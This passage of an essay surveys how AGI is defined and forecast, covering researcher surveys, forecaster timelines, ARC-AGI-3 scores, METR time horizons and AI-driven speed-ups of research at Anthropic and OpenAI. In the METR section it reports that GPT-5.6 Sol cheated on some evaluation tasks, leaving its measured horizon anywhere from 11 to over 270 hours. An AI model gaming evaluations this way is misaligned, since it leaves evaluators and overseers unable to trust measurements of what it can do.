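But Maudlin's point about background knowledge also matters for breadth. A student who wins a gold medal in mathematics can almost certainly count the chairs in a room and remember what her teacher said last week, because nearly everyone can. We can't infer the same from a model's gold medal. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in the ten-domain profile and none for storing new memories. We can therefore require more evidence of breadth from a machine than from a person without being prejudiced against machines.

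Daniel Story, another reader, noticed that the definition seems to change during the argument. The four researchers begin with a definition that covers almost all human cognitive tasks. But when critics object that a model has no body, they call the objection an anthropocentric bias and point to Stephen Hawking, who worked through text and synthesised speech. Controlling a hand is something human brains do, so leaving it out narrows the claim.

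They answer a similar objection, that models do not set their own goals, by comparing the models to the oracle of Delphi, which answered only when consulted. Will Conner found this reply far too quick. It works if intelligence means answering well, but much of running a shop is noticing what needs doing before anyone asks. *Turing cycles* (2026) adds that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term many people define more strictly.

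The *Nature* argument works against anyone who demands perfection from a machine. But it doesn't show that AI is converging on human breadth, because a system can do well in many fields and still lack some ability that every adult has.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman was also more tentative than his phrase "AGI era" suggests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying that people may later date the creation of AGI to around the time of GPT-6 Astra, and perhaps to that model.

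Most researchers do not think AGI is here yet. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. With so few respondents, these figures are only a rough guide.

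### How wording moves the date

The research group AI Impacts has run much larger surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, in which researchers considered two milestones. AI Impacts defines the first, high-level machine intelligence, as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, full automation of labour, is reached when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

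The researchers' combined forecasts gave the first milestone a 50% chance by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task, people can build machines for every occupation. The second milestone should therefore come no later than the first, but the group contradicted itself by placing it 69 years later. Individual researchers may not have contradicted themselves, because not everyone answered both questions.

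*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the date is later because full automation also requires economic deployment. But the definition requires only that someone *could* build the machines. The order of the questions may matter more. Participants had to think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, before giving a date for all occupations, and it is easier to believe that a machine will do "every task" than that it will replace a surgeon.

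AI Impacts published a newer round in September 2026, though it had collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date for every task was now 2042 and the date for every occupation 2098, still 56 years apart. The date for every task had hardly moved between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2059), but then moved 17 years earlier in about two and a half years. AI's progress had evidently surprised researchers. Anyone who expects more surprises in the same direction should expect a date before 2042, but they cannot work out from the survey how much earlier.

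The sample also has limits. AI Impacts invited people who had published in leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 responses remained. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

People tend to give later dates when researchers name a year and ask how likely an AI milestone is by then than when researchers name a probability and ask for the year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes how analysts must also use judgement to turn each person's few answers into a full probability curve and then to combine the curves. The method of combining them can matter a lot. As a simple example, if three people's best guesses are 2030, 2045 and 2200, the middle one is 2045 but the average is about 2092.

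Other surveys have asked about methods instead of dates. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported that 76% of the researchers it surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Reasoning models were only a few months old then, so "current approaches" would mean something different today. Still, 52.4% of respondents to the Cybernews survey said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought existing methods were enough. Someone who believes a breakthrough is necessary could also expect AGI soon, since the breakthrough could come soon.

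### What forecasters expect

Shane Legg, who helped spread the term AGI, divides it into stages. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

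The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

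The 2050 figure therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. The experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it happens this century, so their overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The question's criteria are also strict. A system that outperformed professionals in every office job except one would not count, and a system that met the definition would still have to persuade half the panel.

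Prediction markets and models based on computing power give dates in the 2030s for AI with human breadth, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions on this. The easier one requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and explore an old Atari game. The harder one adds tasks such as assembling a model car from its instructions. Forecasters have put the harder milestone years after the easier one.

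In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives a 50% chance that it will exist by 2034. He forecasts actual use separately, with an even chance that it would take another ten years or more for AI to be doing half of those jobs.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work, before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development.

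| Forecaster | What would count | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| Legg | The cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Alexander | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| AI Impacts survey | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
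| AI Impacts survey | Machines possible for every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

Different definitions cannot explain the whole range of forecasts, because Lifland and colleagues expect a more impressive system than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts do, and expect it more than 20 years earlier. The two groups disagree about whether AI will soon speed up its own development. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar divide in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories. The laboratory staff see unreleased systems, but they work for companies that benefit from high expectations, so neither group is clearly the better guide.

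### Games without instructions

We can check such forecasts against how long AI has taken to pass tests that people find easy. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are the best-known series of these tests. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The *Leaderboard* of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes these versions as measures of passive reasoning.

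ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games with no instructions. The player has to discover what each control does, what the goal is and how to reach it, and then use that knowledge on harder levels. People can solve all of the games. A model loses points for using more actions than people do. The scoring rule squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that needs twice as many actions on a level gets 25% for it, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A very low score can therefore mean either that a model failed or that it won slowly.

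| Benchmark | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3: 0% (2020) | An early version of OpenAI's o3: 75.7% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Leading models: under 5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77.1% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model: 0.50% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% (September 2026) |

The first version lasted five years, the second about 11 months, and the third about six. Developers knew about the later versions from the start and had strong reasons to work on them, so attention to this kind of puzzle may explain part of the acceleration. Still, the record is a reason not to assume that any test AI currently fails will be a lasting barrier.

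The size of the latest jump depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 62.7% score for its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's methods of managing the model's memory.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses a long history so that it fits in the model's input. The model then solved all six levels of one game where no leading model had got past the first with the official harness.

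The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score seems more relevant to what AI can do, because human players also remember what they have just tried. Live Science reports that, with its memory intact, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average. Within six months, AI went from scoring almost nothing on these games to playing them better than people, and it spent little time near the human level.

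ARC Prize does not regard this as proof of AGI. The games are closed, the same action in the same position always has the same result, and every level has a definite solution. A new employee, by contrast, has to learn an unfamiliar office where colleagues change their minds and nobody confirms that a task is complete.

### METR's time horizon

A second measure uses work instead of puzzles. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has people complete a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

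$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which it has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works, which is usually much less than h.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and β is 0.6. It would succeed at about 86% of two-hour tasks and 23% of 64-hour tasks. It would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of about 3.2 hours or less. It would fail half of 16-hour tasks, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a person could rely on it for two days of work.

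METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Progress has been faster than cautious forecasts predicted. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that the best 80% horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The experts expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected this by 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2026.

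METR had too few long tasks to keep measuring the top of the range reliably. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so one chance success or failure among those five can change the estimate a lot. Understanding AI reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

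Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on some tasks. The model's time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. This is expected because an error that stretches every horizon equally does not affect how fast they double.

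In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took them 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's chart do not represent equal progress, which is one reason to be careful about extending the line to tasks that take people months.

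METR updated its chart in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

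### What remains weak

Models showed weak judgement on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody has a program that checks whether a research question is worth asking, so reinforcement learning is harder to apply here than in coding and mathematics.

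In ordinary office work, AI is broadly competent but not yet dependable. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how models handled more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% by autumn 2025. Abilities improved gradually across many tasks instead of jumping in a few, which supports the view that AI is becoming broader.

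If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to complete most text-based tasks at minimally sufficient quality 88 to 97% of the time by 2030. A person doing five such tasks a day would fail about once every two days at 88% and once every seven days at 97%. Some employers could accept that failure rate, but it would be too high for a pharmacy.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where real research is messier than METR's tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would suggest. That comparison covers only a few months, and Naam had hardly any data from Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest. But he is right that real work is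 a better test than benchmarks when data are available.

Learning on the job is harder to assess. Models can now keep notes and condense long histories, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much this helps within a single session. But it is not yet clear that notes can replace what an employee learns in a year. Alexander says his forecast could be too early, partly because continuous learning might become a bottleneck that a scratchpad cannot fix. Newer models are also not better in every way. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

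Physical work seems furthest behind. When 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have staff remotely steer the robot through chores it could not yet do. Most of the forecasts above cover only cognitive, non-physical or white-collar work. If human breadth includes physical tasks such as cooking dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen, those dates are too early, unless very capable AI soon solves robotics too.

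AI has already passed some of the limits that Korteling and colleagues described in 2021. General language models now do much of what these researchers expected connected narrow systems to do. The researchers also thought a human-like partner would be very hard to build. For conversation, this proved wrong within a few years, as the Turing test result shows, but it still looks right for a partner that can also do physical tasks such as carrying shopping. General models now handle surprises well in small games, but METR's results suggest that they still find unstructured work difficult. Korteling and colleagues were most successful in predicting that machines would have different strengths from ours, and less successful in predicting which tasks people would still do better.

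### Milestones that do not require human breadth

Forecasters who care about the effects of AI increasingly use narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Its Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is roughly the point at which such a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A system could reach either milestone and still be very bad at comforting a child or folding a shirt.

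These milestones are easier to define than to forecast. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought it would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered the horizon a weak basis for the forecast, since nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers.

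METR supplied such evidence on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 80% of 0.9).

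Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They published quickly and could not fully explain why their old model was wrong, which is a reason to trust the new one less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a 2027 arrival somewhat below 50%.

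Other figures from the companies suggest how much work AI already does. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic estimates that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of its research and development work. This corresponds to level 3 on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour.

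Such figures are better at measuring how much work AI does than how much difference it makes. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the models improved only about twice as fast. Limited computing power or the need for human decisions may be holding up the work, and people may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but people could easily misjudge AI's effect again.

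Anthropic's models sped up its research while people still directed the work and AI was still poor at judgement, so the speed-up did not depend on human breadth or a human-like profile. Someone waiting for a human-like system would miss such changes. A government that planned to act only once a machine could do everything a person can do might lose years it could have used to prepare.

The narrower milestones could also bring breadth closer. If AI takes over AI research, it can work on the abilities it lacks, and it might quickly gain those that need only computing. Physical skills may take longer because they require practice in the real world. A robot learning to cook, for example, has to practice with real food, and faster research does not shorten cooking times.
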